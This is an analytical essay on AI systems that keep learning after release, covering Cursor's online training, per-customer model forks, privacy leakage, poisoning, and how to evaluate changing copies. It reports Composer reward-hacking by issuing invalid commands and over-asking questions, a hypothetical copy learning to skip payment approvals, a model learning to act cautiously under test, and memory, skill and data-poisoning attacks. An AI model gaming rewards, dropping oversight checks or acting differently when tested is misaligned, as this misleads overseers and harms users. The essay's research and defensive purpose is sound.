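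The author thinks current weaknesses arise because models aren't yet good at writing and using notes, and suggests training them to improve. One instance would do a task and write notes, another would attempt further tasks with those notes, and training would reward their combined success while penalising length. Most of the later tasks would be similar to the first, but some would be unrelated so that the model learns when to ignore its notes. Nobody had tested the scheme when the author described it.

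Readers objected that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context, but not how to play like the best human players. The author replied that a model could write down its mistakes in a new game and improve from one session to the next. That seems likely to work for a beginner's mistakes, but it is less clear that written advice can replace the judgement strong players develop through thousands of games.

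Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, has also disputed Patel's view in his newsletter Interconnects. A reader suggested that the two were partly discussing different things, since Patel meant lasting changes to a model's weights and Lambert's "memory" was closer to learning from context. The reader also cited Hinton's view that training a model and using it are parts of one continuous process.

The experiments give each side some support. Shenfeld and colleagues' test on recent disasters suggested that notes are enough for plain facts, and the bank tests extend this to procedures that a model can state as rules. But having the information isn't always enough. On the same benchmark, the best models in earlier tests completed only about 40% of the tasks even with the relevant policy documents in the prompt. Mistral was also unreliable with its own notes. After solving a task, it solved it again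 on the next attempt only 65% of the time, compared with 83% for Sonnet.

Training can produce much larger gains in skills that depend on practice, as it did for household chores in the BACAM experiments. Those experiments didn't include an untrained copy with good notes from the same practice, so they don't prove Patel right. A larger model might also have used such notes better than a small one.

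Until someone makes that comparison, the choice between a note and training depends mostly on whether a person could write the lesson down for a competent colleague. A short note can explain how to recognise a doubled invoice, and a developer can send it to 1,000 firms the same day. The biologist in Patel's example would find it harder to describe how she tells a macrophage from a similar dot on her laboratory's slides, so training on her decisions would probably work better.

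## What deployed systems do

Companies that sell AI products differ in whether their systems learn through stored notes or further training, and in whether customers share one model or get separate ones. The best-known chatbots keep their weights frozen and update only the notes. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, retrains shared models on its users' behaviour several times a day, and a newer group of companies trains a separate model for each customer. Nearly all the published results come from the companies themselves.

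### Frozen weights

Large developers mostly don't change a model's weights after release, and improve their products by releasing new models. In a post on Cursor's blog, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) says that most other providers train on fixed datasets or pay people to label examples, and release a new model every few months.

A company can still improve a product built on a frozen model by changing the scaffold, the software around the model. Trajectory, a startup founded by former Google DeepMind and Apple researchers, sells this as a service. According to AI Engineer, a conference organiser, it helps customers tune the scaffold around closed models to improve accuracy or reduce running costs.

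Some people at the large developers expect the weights to start changing too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026. Google has published research designs, including Titans, in which the main model stays frozen while a small memory module updates its own weights when the input is surprising. A later Google model, HOPE, has layers that learn at different speeds. The publication Transformer notes that HOPE beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests did not cover learning new skills in real work.

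### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. The model runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and the programmer can press Tab to accept its suggestion. In September 2025 it handled over 400 million requests a day, so the company had a large record of which suggestions people accepted and rejected.

Wrong suggestions distract people, so the system has to judge when to show nothing. According to a 2022 analysis that Jain cites, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small separate model to score each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, the editor showed nothing. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when to make a suggestion.

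In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab therefore does best by making suggestions only when p is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and whether Tab can jump to other places in the code and suggest more there.

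The training estimates how to change the weights θ from the formula

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)]

Here J is the average reward, s the state of the user's code, a the model's action, π the probability that the model gives to that action, and R the reward. Each update makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The average E has to be taken over the current model's actions. Once the weights change, the old records come from the previous model, so Cursor has to send the new version to users before it can calculate the next update properly. Rolling out a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab would handle about 25 to 33 million requests.

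Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if users had accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions, they would accept about 303 of the new model's 790, and rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to about 487. Fewer unwanted suggestions would help users concentrate, but the figures suggest that Tab mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. They provide little evidence about whether it learned to write better code.

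Cursor doesn't explain in the post how it made the comparison. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, cite Cursor's two figures as evidence that deployed systems should never stop learning, but did not test them independently.

### Cursor Composer

Composer, Cursor's programming agent, has a harder job. It reads files, runs commands and makes edits over many steps. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post from March 2026, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

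1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version and turns their responses into rewards.
2. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and makes the changes.
3. It runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for any significant loss of ability.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version, and the cycle starts again.

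Developers usually train such agents in simulated programming environments. Jackson and colleagues say a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent, and learning from real users avoids simulating either.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users over the same period. Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies and waited 10.3% less time for responses. This is better evidence than comparing one month with the next, because any change in the users' work should affect both groups. But Jackson and colleagues don't say how many people took part in the test, how long it lasted, or exactly which versions it compared. The quality gains are also fairly small, although a company that can release several versions a day might accumulate many of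 them.

The training also taught Composer to exploit faults in its reward, a problem known as reward hacking. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. For example, if the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6, whereas a discarded example counts as 0. Cursor fixed the fault by treating invalid commands as failures.

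In the other case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward stopped Composer from asking more and more of them. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply, but Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

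Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because people who need working code will complain. That depends on how soon the trouble appears. Arjun Karanam, a cofounder of Trajectory, says in Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *Continual Learning* that people tend to accept whatever a coding agent does and discover five saved changes later that it broke everything. Composer normally gets its feedback within an hour. An edit that causes a fault the following week could therefore still earn a reward, and training would then make such edits more common for every user. Cursor expects slower but clearer feedback as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge a finished piece of work.

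### Ride matching, keyboards and robots

In 2021 the ride company Lyft introduced a system that decides which driver to send to which passenger and keeps updating its estimates from the results. Behdin and colleagues describe it as the first documented ride-matching system to learn this way after release. Lyft tested it with switchback experiments, which typically alternate between two systems in the same place over successive periods. An ordinary A/B test would have been misleading because a driver sent to one passenger is unavailable to others, so each group would have affected the other.

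Lyft's new matching system reportedly let drivers complete millions more rides a year and raised annual revenue by over $30 million. Lyft's researchers credit its ability to adapt during use. But if they compared it with an older matching system, they could not tell how much of the gain came from continued learning and how much from a better design. A comparison with a frozen copy of the new system would have been more informative. The researchers also acknowledged that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

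Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is the standard example of federated averaging in a product. Phones train a small word-prediction model on what their owners type. Word predictions are much easier to check than accounting work, because the next word the owner types shows whether the prediction was right.

The 96 robots described earlier also improve one shared model, but their training uses successful runs, whereas Cursor's also uses suggestions that users reject. Cursor can learn by trial and error on the public much more easily because a rejected suggestion takes only a moment of the user's attention, while a failed robot run may take time or damage something.

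### Training a model for one customer

Cursor's method relies on a very large number of users. If the company replaced Tab with 1,000 forks that shared the traffic equally, each fork would take 1,000 times as long to receive the same number of requests, so a two-hour cycle would last 83 days. A fork could use smaller batches, but Jackson and colleagues say that even Composer's shared training needs large ones because the feedback is noisy. A company that trains on a single customer's work therefore needs a method that learns more from each example.

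Thinking Machines Lab leaves that problem to the customer. Its Tinker service, which trains low-rank adapters for language models, became generally available in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The customer writes a simple program as if for a single processor, and Tinker spreads the work over many chips and saves versions during training. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company added its own model, Inkling, in July 2026 and also published the model's full weights. Tinker doesn't make a model learn continually by itself, so an accounting firm using it would have to decide when to train, on which records, and whether the result was better.

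Engram, founded by Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, wants to automate more of this. Lin also led the experiments on sparse updates described earlier. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders describe training a model for each team inside the software the team already uses. They name Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey as partners. The training uses documents, conversations with agents and people's feedback to update several kinds of adapters. It requires access to a model's weights, so it is easiest with open models.

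Biderman says a trained model can sometimes use 100 tokens to answer a question that would take the best general models 100,000, because it doesn't have to search the same files again. He gives no measurements. He also says nobody has worked out what to train into a model and what to leave in files. Lin says everyone is still waiting for an AI "intern" that people can teach over time and that really improves, and she thinks notes and prompts alone won't produce one.

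Trajectory lets companies retrain open models on feedback from their own products. Its customers include the financial AI company Rogo, the customer-support company Decagon, and Harvey. Karanam thinks the most useful signals are edits, undone actions and repeated attempts, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are very noisy. He distinguishes a complaint, which shows only that something went wrong, from a correction, which also shows what the right answer was.

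Trajectory also tries to sort lessons by whom they concern. If a tool keeps failing when an agent uses it in a certain way, everyone benefits from training the model to use it better. If one user dislikes a feature, the preference belongs in that user's context. A fact that may change, such as a company's removal from a stock exchange, belongs in the scaffold. Karanam says people should not have to make these choices by hand, but he describes automating them as a research problem.

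Trajectory has developed versions of self-distillation to learn more from each example. In self-distillation, a model given a helpful hint teaches the same model without the hint. Trajectory's chief executive, Ronak Malde, described the difficulties in a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026). The method became unstable in a 120-billion-parameter model on tasks with 50 to 100 tool calls. On long tasks, the student drifted far from the route the teacher would have taken. The teacher's corrections then favoured words such as "wait" and "but" so often that the student reconsidered its work instead of finishing it.

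The hint can also teach the model to skip necessary work. If a user can't log in and the hint is that the login token has expired, the student may learn to assume an expired token next time instead of investigating. Trajectory has a language model rewrite such a hint as advice to look at the logs. It also adjusts how much the student learns from each step according to how far student and teacher disagree. Malde says that with these remedies the 120-billion-parameter model did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on a benchmark of long professional tasks. The summary includes no scores, and no evidence on retention of older skills, which Wang and colleagues found to be self-distillation's greatest weakness.

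Malde calls current practice "pseudo-continual learning". Records arrive all the time, but Trajectory trains on them in batches and then uploads the new model. By that standard, Cursor's loops are also fast batch training.

### Who owns the changes and where they go

Trajectory encourages its customers to use open models so that they can own the resulting weights. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), when a customer trains one of the company's own models, the company keeps ownership of the original weights, θ₀, but makes no claim to the customer's changes, τ. If either side ends the agreement, the customer normally has 30 days to export its data and any weights that the terms allow it to download. This eases the lock-in that Patel and Hagiu worry about, at least for those weights. The Engram interview leaves open who would own a team's adapter.

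Thinking Machines Lab also promises not to train on customers' data or share that data with others for training. Like the sealed models Hagiu describes, this protects customers but rules out shared learning. Contracts limit the larger developers too. Anthropic's *commercial terms* bar it from training on customers' content, though its *Service Specific Terms* describe a programme through which customers can opt in.

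None of the three companies that train separate models describes merging its customers' forks. Besides the obstacles already described, another is that customers may start from different open models. Developers do merge forks they have trained themselves, as with Llama 3 and Gemma 2. In those cases, one company controls the starting point, the data and the tests.

Lessons can still spread on a smaller scale, because the customer of a training service is often a software company with many customers of its own. If Trajectory trains a separate fork for Harvey, Harvey's clients could all share that fork. A maker of bookkeeping software could likewise share one model among 1,000 accounting firms, if the firms agreed. Cursor might move from a shared model towards separate ones, since it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

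Karanam suggests a way for such software companies to learn when their contracts forbid training on clients' data. They would measure general patterns in the data, generate artificial examples and check that the examples had a similar distribution to the real data. Like the practice ledgers that a fork might invent for distillation, these examples could easily leave out rare cases.

Biderman hopes workers will eventually be able to take some of the skills they have taught an AI to their next job, without their old employer's secrets, but he presents this as a distant goal. Training one model on another's outputs is already common. Axios reports that Thinking Machines Lab used data generated by existing open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training.

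### Reading the companies' figures

A product can improve even if its model isn't learning well from use, because other things change at the same time. The company may alter the scaffold, buy faster servers or attract more experienced customers. Users also adapt to the model. Karanam observes that people stop asking an agent for things it gets wrong, and attempt more as models improve.

This can make an improving agent look worse. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks throughout the year, while training raises its success at hard ones from 40% to 60%. If users respond by increasing the share of hard tasks from 10% to 40%, its overall success rate falls from 85% to 78%. An agent that is getting worse can also appear to improve if disappointed users give it only simple work.

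Cursor could measure the value of continued learning by freezing one version of Composer and giving it to a random group of users for several months. A second group would get the version updated every five hours, and a third would get a version retrained once a month on the same records. All three versions would need the same scaffold and servers. If the monthly version did as well as the one updated every five hours, the more frequent updates would be unnecessary. Testing separate forks would be harder, because a company would have to train them for randomly chosen customers and give similar customers a shared model.

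Companies also choose what to publish. At five hours per cycle, Cursor could produce 33 versions of Composer in a week, and outsiders don't know how many failed its tests or made users less satisfied after release. Cursor was unusually frank about two reward hacks, but it could only report those it noticed. Companies that sell training for single customers have even less reason to publicise a fork that got worse. UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round* reports that Sequoia, which hosted Karanam's talk, also led the investment in his company.

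## Privacy leaks and poisoned lessons in shared learning

Companies that train a separate model for each customer keep one customer's secrets out of another's copy, but they give up shared learning. A developer that wants both privacy and shared learning has to pass the accounting firm's skill with doubled invoices to the other 999 firms without revealing that the builder runs short of cash every August. It also has to guard against faulty or malicious lessons from the firms, which could spread to everyone in the same way.

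### How updates reveal training data

In federated learning, firms send weight updates and keep their records, but an update can reveal a good deal about the records behind it. Suppose a small network sorts payments into classes such as "on time" and "late". Its last layer has one adjustable number, called a bias, for each class. In one training step with learning rate η, the bias for class c changes by

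Δb_c = η × (f_c − p_c)

where f_c is the share of the firm's examples in class c, and p_c is the average probability that the network gave to that class. If η is 0.1, the network expected 10% of payments to be late, and the bias for "late" rises by 0.02, then 30% of the firm's payments were late. A server that can estimate p_c can work this out without seeing a single invoice.

Real training takes many steps, but it leaves similar traces. In *FedReason*, Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 inspect the weights of image classifiers from ten simulated clients and write programs to combine them. The part of the last layer that handles a class changes differently if the client has no examples of that class, so the server can infer a client's mix of labels from its weights. In one run, Claude correctly inferred that nearly all of one client's images belonged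 to a single class.

These were small models with a fixed list of classes. A language model has no output labelled "short of cash in August", so this inference would be harder. But *Federated Agent Optimization* cites attacks that recover training text itself from weight updates.

A merged model's answers can also leak private information. The survey *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes research on models that had "unlearned" some of their training data. Comparing a model's answers from before and after the deletion revealed more about whose data it had been trained on than questioning the original model alone. A customer who compares two monthly releases of a merged model might likewise learn something about a firm that joined or left in between.

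### How memory stores reveal their contents

Notes are easier to read than weights, which helps developers but also anyone trying to steal private information. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) cites a study of 17,022 publicly shared skills, the files of instructions and code that agents reuse. The study found leaked passwords, access keys or similar secrets in 520 of them. The checker found about three quarters of the cases only by analysing the instructions and code together. Skills distilled from one person's records may also let an agent disclose facts about that person or imitate their writing, and *When Agents Learn to Be You* (2026) tests for both.

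Storing summaries instead of the original text helps only partly. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, cite a test in which summaries reduced exact extraction of planted secrets by 64% to 76%. They then showed that an outsider can infer private facts from an agent's choices without access to its memory. For example, if an agent picks vegetarian restaurants and later orders vegetarian catering, though nobody mentioned a diet, its user is probably vegetarian. By their measure, this approach recovered more than six times as much private information as the next best attack.

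A supplier could similarly notice that the accountants' agent asks for later payment dates on the builder's bills every August. Keeping the note in a private file wouldn't prevent this, because the note is useful only if the agent acts on it. When Li, Xiao and colleagues tested defences that checked individual responses, much of the leakage remained. A stricter defence that took account of earlier interactions reduced the leakage but made the agent less useful.

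### Filtering lessons before sharing them

*Federated Agent Optimization* proposes a scheme for sharing abstracted experience in which a firm shares a lesson only if a minimum number of its records (n_min) show the same pattern. The firm's agent also removes identifying details.

With a threshold of 20 records, forty doubled invoices would be enough for the skill to pass the test. But if the builder paid 15 suppliers late in each of four Augusts, his habit would produce 60 records and pass too. The firm would do better to count clients instead of records, since only one client shows the August pattern. Even then, as *Federated Agent Optimization* acknowledges, an abstract business rule can be a trade secret. The paper defines the problem, classifies existing methods and proves some mathematical results, but its main text reports no experiments.

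Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *FederatedSkill*, tested a system of this kind with three agents that did office tasks such as filling in document templates. After each round, every agent wrote a patch, a set of changes to its library of skills, with instructions to leave out names, numbers and other details of the task. A server agent read the patches and prepared a separate updated library for each of the three agents. Sharing raised the success rate by an average of 14 percentage points over learning alone, across five families of tasks and three models. It did better in 12 of the 15 comparisons and tied in the other three.

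Yang and colleagues also listed 1,123 sensitive items from the agents' work and measured how many of them an outsider could find in different texts.

| Text available to the outsider | Sensitive items revealed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary summary of the work | 52.0% |
| Public description of the task | 22.5% |
| Patch sent to the server | 5.1% |
| Skill library after the last round | 3.1% |
| Update returned to the clients | 0.09% |

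The instructions to generalise made a large difference, and the patches revealed no bank account numbers. But the public description gave away more than a fifth of the items, so some of them can't have been very secret. The audit also looked for separate items such as names and prices, but a patch could omit the builder's name and still describe a local building company that never pays in August. Lin, Wang and Zhang cite another test in which filtering removed every name it was designed to catch, yet an outsider could still identify the source of a skill more often than by chance.

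Stronger filtering can remove what makes a lesson useful. In a test the survey describes, an agent could sometimes infer a sensitive fact by combining several memories. Masking the values in those memories cut disclosure from 13.9% of cases to zero, but it also cut task completion from 20.2% to 5.2%. Removing only the cues that linked the memories cut disclosure to 5.6% and left completion at 19.2%, although the agent refused about twice as many requests as before. This suggests a developer should first find out how memories could reveal a secret and then remove as little as possible.

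### Hiding each update in a sum

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the firms' updates without seeing any single one. In a simple version, each pair of firms agrees on a secret random number, which one firm adds to its update and the other subtracts. With three firms, the server receives

τ₁ + r₁₂ + r₁₃

τ₂ − r₁₂ + r₂₃

τ₃ − r₁₃ − r₂₃

Each line looks random on its own, but the random numbers cancel when you add the lines, leaving τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃. A real system also has to handle firms that drop out halfway, because their random numbers would otherwise not cancel.

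Lin, Wang and Zhang point out that the protection fails if too many participants collude or if someone can enter many fake firms, and that it can also fail over several rounds. If 1,000 firms contribute in January, and in February the accounting firm drops out while the others contribute nearly the same updates, the difference between the two sums is roughly the accounting firm's January update.

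Secure aggregation does not protect the contents of the sum itself. If the accounting firm's update includes the builder's habit, so does the total, and any customer can question the merged model about it. The method also helps little with notes, because paragraphs of text can't be added up. But it can protect simple counts. *Federated Agent Optimization* suggests adding up how often each software tool succeeded across all firms, so that everyone learns which tools work without seeing any firm's figures.

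### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the finished result. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training with added noise, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one unit of data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

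A small ε means that replacing one unit hardly changes the chance of any result. The term δ allows for a tiny probability that this limit fails.

Suppose the unit is everything in the builder's books, δ is negligible, and a supplier thinks there is a 10% chance that the builder has trouble with cash. If ε is 0.5, what the supplier learns from the model can raise that estimate to at most about 15%. If ε is 8, the limit is 99.7%, so the guarantee gives almost no protection. The guarantee covers only what the builder's own books add. If the model learns from hundreds of other builders' books that builders run short of cash in August, the supplier may still suspect that this one does too.

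The choice of what unit to protect therefore matters as much as ε. Developers often protect a single record, but the builder's habit may appear in many. Lin, Wang and Zhang note that for a fact spread over k records, the general guarantee weakens from ε to kε, and δ also grows. With 20 records and an ε of 0.5 for each, the combined ε is 10, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 22,000 (e¹⁰), before counting δ.

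Protecting a firm's whole contribution avoids that problem but requires more noise. The developer can cap the length of each firm's update at 1 and add random noise to the sum. With δ at one in 100,000 and ε at 0.5, a standard formula gives the noise in any one direction a typical size of

(2/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) ≈ 19

If 200 firms have all learned to spot doubled invoices and their updates point the same way, the updates add up to 200, well above the noise. If only the accounting firm has learned it, its update contributes at most 1, too little to stand out from the noise. Like plain averaging, differential privacy hides the builder's secret but loses the rare skill. Each further release also weakens the protection. By simple addition, twelve monthly releases at ε = 0.5 each bring the total ε to 6.

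The best-known large-scale measurement of how much privacy protection reduces a model's usefulness comes from VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy and released in September 2025. Its privacy guarantee applies to passages of 1,024 tokens, with ε at 2. Google judged the model about as useful as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. Protecting only what forks learn later might reduce usefulness less, since their pretrained state wouldn't need the same treatment. According to *Federated Agent Optimization*, existing methods for sharing text or rules between agents use no formal privacy mechanism, and only two of them, including FederatedSkill, test their uploads for leaks.

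### Poisoned updates

A malicious contributor can damage the shared model by sending a corrupted update or training on false data. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues compared several defences when three of ten clients were malicious. The table gives the final model's accuracy at sorting images into ten classes, where random guessing would score 10%. With only honest clients, plain averaging reached 87.3%.

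| How the server combines updates | Reversed updates | False labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10.0% | 78.9% |
| Median of each weight | 57.2% | 71.2% |
| Krum | 51.8% | 52.7% |
| FLTrust | 86.0% | 86.2% |
| FedReason | 85.2% | 84.9% |

Krum keeps only the update most similar to its neighbours. FLTrust trains its own update on a small trusted dataset and favours clients whose updates point the same way. FedReason also had trusted images, but Claude used them only to test candidate models. The two methods with trusted data did far better than the two that relied on agreement between clients, so a developer would want its own reliable test cases.

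These defences can also mistake an unusual client for a malicious one. With no attackers at all, Krum scored 34 percentage points lower than plain averaging. In a different test, FedReason reduced the weight of an honest client in 11 of 60 rounds because its images came almost entirely from one class. A firm could be mistaken for an attacker in the same way if it were the only one that had learned to spot doubled invoices.

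Three attackers in ten is a severe test, but large pools may be vulnerable to far fewer. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden fault in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed hardly changed with the size of the model and its training data, and a single firm could easily contribute that many. The fault they tested was fairly harmless, since it only made the models write nonsense after a certain phrase.

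Secure aggregation makes such attacks harder to deal with because it hides individual updates, and Krum, FLTrust and FedReason all require access to them. If the sum of the updates makes the model worse, the server can reject the whole round but can't identify which firm was responsible. The developer could add up the updates in groups of 20 firms and reject only the bad groups. Rejecting a group would still discard up to 19 honest firms' lessons, and each firm's update would be hidden among 20 instead of 1,000.

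Differential privacy is easier to combine with a defence against poisoning. Its cap on the length of updates stops one firm from overwhelming the rest. Its definition also ensures that replacing one honest update with a malicious one can raise the chance of any bad result to at most e^ε times what it was, plus δ. But 20 firms working together weaken this limit, just as 20 records about the builder weaken his privacy.

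Each firm could also test the lessons it receives. *Federated Agent Optimization* proposes that a firm accept a lesson only if it improves results on the firm's own reserved tasks by more than 2e, where

e = √{[(m + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/η)] / 2n}

Here m is the number of lessons on offer, n the number of reserved tasks and η the accepted risk of doing worse than by learning alone. With ten lessons, 200 tasks and a 5% risk, a lesson would have to raise the success rate by 33 percentage points to pass. Even with 10,000 tasks, it would have to add 4.6 points. Most genuine lessons would fail this test, but a lesson with a hidden fault could still pass if the fault never appeared in the reserved tasks.

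### Poisoned notes and skills

Attackers can also plant false notes in a memory store. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), planting succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In tests of the whole process across several models, the attack altered 41% to 74% of answers to closely related requests, but at most 1% of answers to unrelated ones.

A successful attack may be hard to notice because the agent can still do its job. *SkillHarm* (2026) measured how often an agent with a poisoned skill completed the user's task and also carried out the attack. Averaged over six agents, this happened in 30.1% of runs with one type of attack and 19.6% with another. These tests concerned single agents, but one bad note in a store that 1,000 firms share could reach them all.

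The developer can at least read and delete a note. But Lin, Wang and Zhang describe experiments in which a blocked entry kept influencing an agent's decisions through later notes derived from it. Removing those notes too requires a record of where each lesson came from. Yang and colleagues' server keeps such a record for every change, but the server can also use it to identify which client contributed each lesson.

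### What customers' contracts allow

Contracts keep much of the most useful data out of any shared training pool. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab all excluded business customers' data from training by default. Personal accounts had looser terms. OpenAI could train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out, and Anthropic began asking personal Claude users to choose whether it could train on theirs.

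A pool built on such terms would contain many lessons from private individuals and few from accounting firms, which are more likely to have rare professional skills. Collecting only task vectors or abstract notes might not avoid the restriction, because both come from the customer's content. A careful developer would therefore ask for explicit permission to use them.

The accounting firm can't make this decision alone either, because the builder gave it his books so that it could do his accounts. Before opting in, it would need his consent or a filter it trusted to keep his information out of the pool.

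## Evaluating and aligning copies that change after release

Even if every firm consents to sharing and nobody sends in poisoned lessons, ordinary work can change a copy in ways its developer never tested. The accounting firm's copy might pass every safety test when it arrives and behave quite differently six months later. The developer would then have to retest it, and 1,000 separate copies need far more testing than one shared model.

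### Why test results go out of date

Before releasing a model, developers test it with fixed sets of questions and have experts try to provoke harmful behaviour. If the weights stay frozen, customers use the same model the developers tested. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes safety training as having a last-mover advantage in this case, because it comes after all other training and no later training can undo it. A copy that keeps learning trains on the customer's work after release, which could undo the safety training.

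Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot, which initially refuses to write malware. In the six months after its release, it picks up attack techniques from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It also refuses less often, because users who object usually turn out to be honest. It may learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them.

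The same could happen at the accounting firm. Suppose the copy won't release a payment without a partner's approval, and a clerk replies that the partner agreed by phone. Perhaps 98 of 100 such claims are true. But the clerk is pleased whenever the copy releases the payment, so a copy rewarded for the clerk's satisfaction gets the same reward whether the claim is true or false, and it learns to stop asking for approval.

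Training can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that talked about goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "nerdy" personality.

Freezing the weights doesn't fully solve the problem, because a copy's notes change its behaviour too. A developer can test a model with invented notes, but months of real notes are hard to imitate because each entry depends on what happened before. Some developers keep dangerous material out of pretraining, but a copy that keeps learning could come across that material later, or an attacker could feed it to the copy one harmless-looking piece at a time.

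### Testing where a copy might go

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it ideal to test a system after every learning step, but infeasible when many copies learn often and separately. They propose testing the model at fixed points and also studying how it is likely to change as it learns.

They write zₛ,ₜ for everything a copy retains after turn t of session s, including its weights and notes. This is too complicated to evaluate directly, so they summarise it in a behavioural profile bₛ,ₜ, which describes what the copy can do and what it tends to do. A release test measures only the first profile. Their proposal adds the following steps:

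1. Evaluators let copies learn over many sessions in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Simulated users react to what the copies do, and some of them try to lead the copies astray.
2. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause the learning and measure each copy's profile.
3. They use the results to train a monitor, which predicts a copy's future profile from its current state and the experience it is about to receive.
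4. After release, the monitor watches the real copies. The developer can pause or reverse a copy's learning if the monitor predicts trouble or can no longer make reliable predictions.

A developer might, for example, simulate a year at 200 accounting firms, with one copy at each. If six copies became careless about approvals, the developer could estimate that about 3% of copies would, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 6%. The estimate would be useful only if the simulated firms resembled real ones.

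Predictions of how copies will behave could fail because small differences between them grow. Suppose the gap between two copies' behaviour doubles every week. A gap that starts at one thousandth of the acceptable limit would exceed it after ten weeks, and measuring the starting point ten times as precisely would extend useful prediction by only about three weeks. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where scientists know the equations well but still can't forecast far ahead.

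The sandbox could also miss a stable pattern of bad behaviour that copies reach only after rare experiences. All 200 simulated copies could settle into good habits while one real firm's unusual clients led its copy into self-reinforcing bad habits. No number of good runs can prove that no such pattern exists.

Developers might avoid both problems by choosing learning methods in which small differences shrink over time, or by limiting how much experience a copy accumulates before its next check. Pacchiardi and colleagues offer no experiments, so nobody knows how serious the problems would be in practice. They cite work in which Bigelow and other researchers predicted how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context, but those changes occur over much less experience than six months of work.

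### How many tests 1,000 forks would need

In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan asks how many continually learning models there will be, how often they will update, and how large the updates will be. In one of her scenarios, each of the 500 largest American companies has its own model, which updates every minute. In another, half of all adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives.

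The first two answers determine how many tests a developer needs to run to check every version. The table assumes that an expert spends half an hour on each set of results.

| Arrangement | Tests per year | Expert hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model, updated weekly | 52 | 26 |
| One shared model, updated every five hours | 1,752 | 876 |
| 1,000 forks, checked weekly | 52,000 | 26,000 |
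| 500 company models, updated every minute | 263 million | 131 million |

At 1,800 working hours a year, the 1,000 forks would need about 14 full-time experts, while the shared model, updated weekly, would need less than a week of one expert's time a year. If specialists also spent a full day trying to provoke bad behaviour in each version, the forks would need well over 200 more people.

Computation is a smaller obstacle, at least for simple question-and-answer tests. Suppose a test has 3,200 questions, each answered ten times, with an average of 500 tokens per answer. Under the earlier assumptions about DeepSeek V3, generating the answers takes about ten minutes of chip time and costs 33 cents, or roughly $17,000 a year for 52,000 tests. This excludes grading, which another model would have to do. Tests in which an agent does long tasks in a simulated office would cost much more.

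Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a test wrongly fails 1% of sound versions, the forks would cause about 520 false alarms a year, compared with one every two years for the weekly shared model. A looser test would miss more real faults, and rare faults are already hard to find. A developer needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 1,000 attempts.

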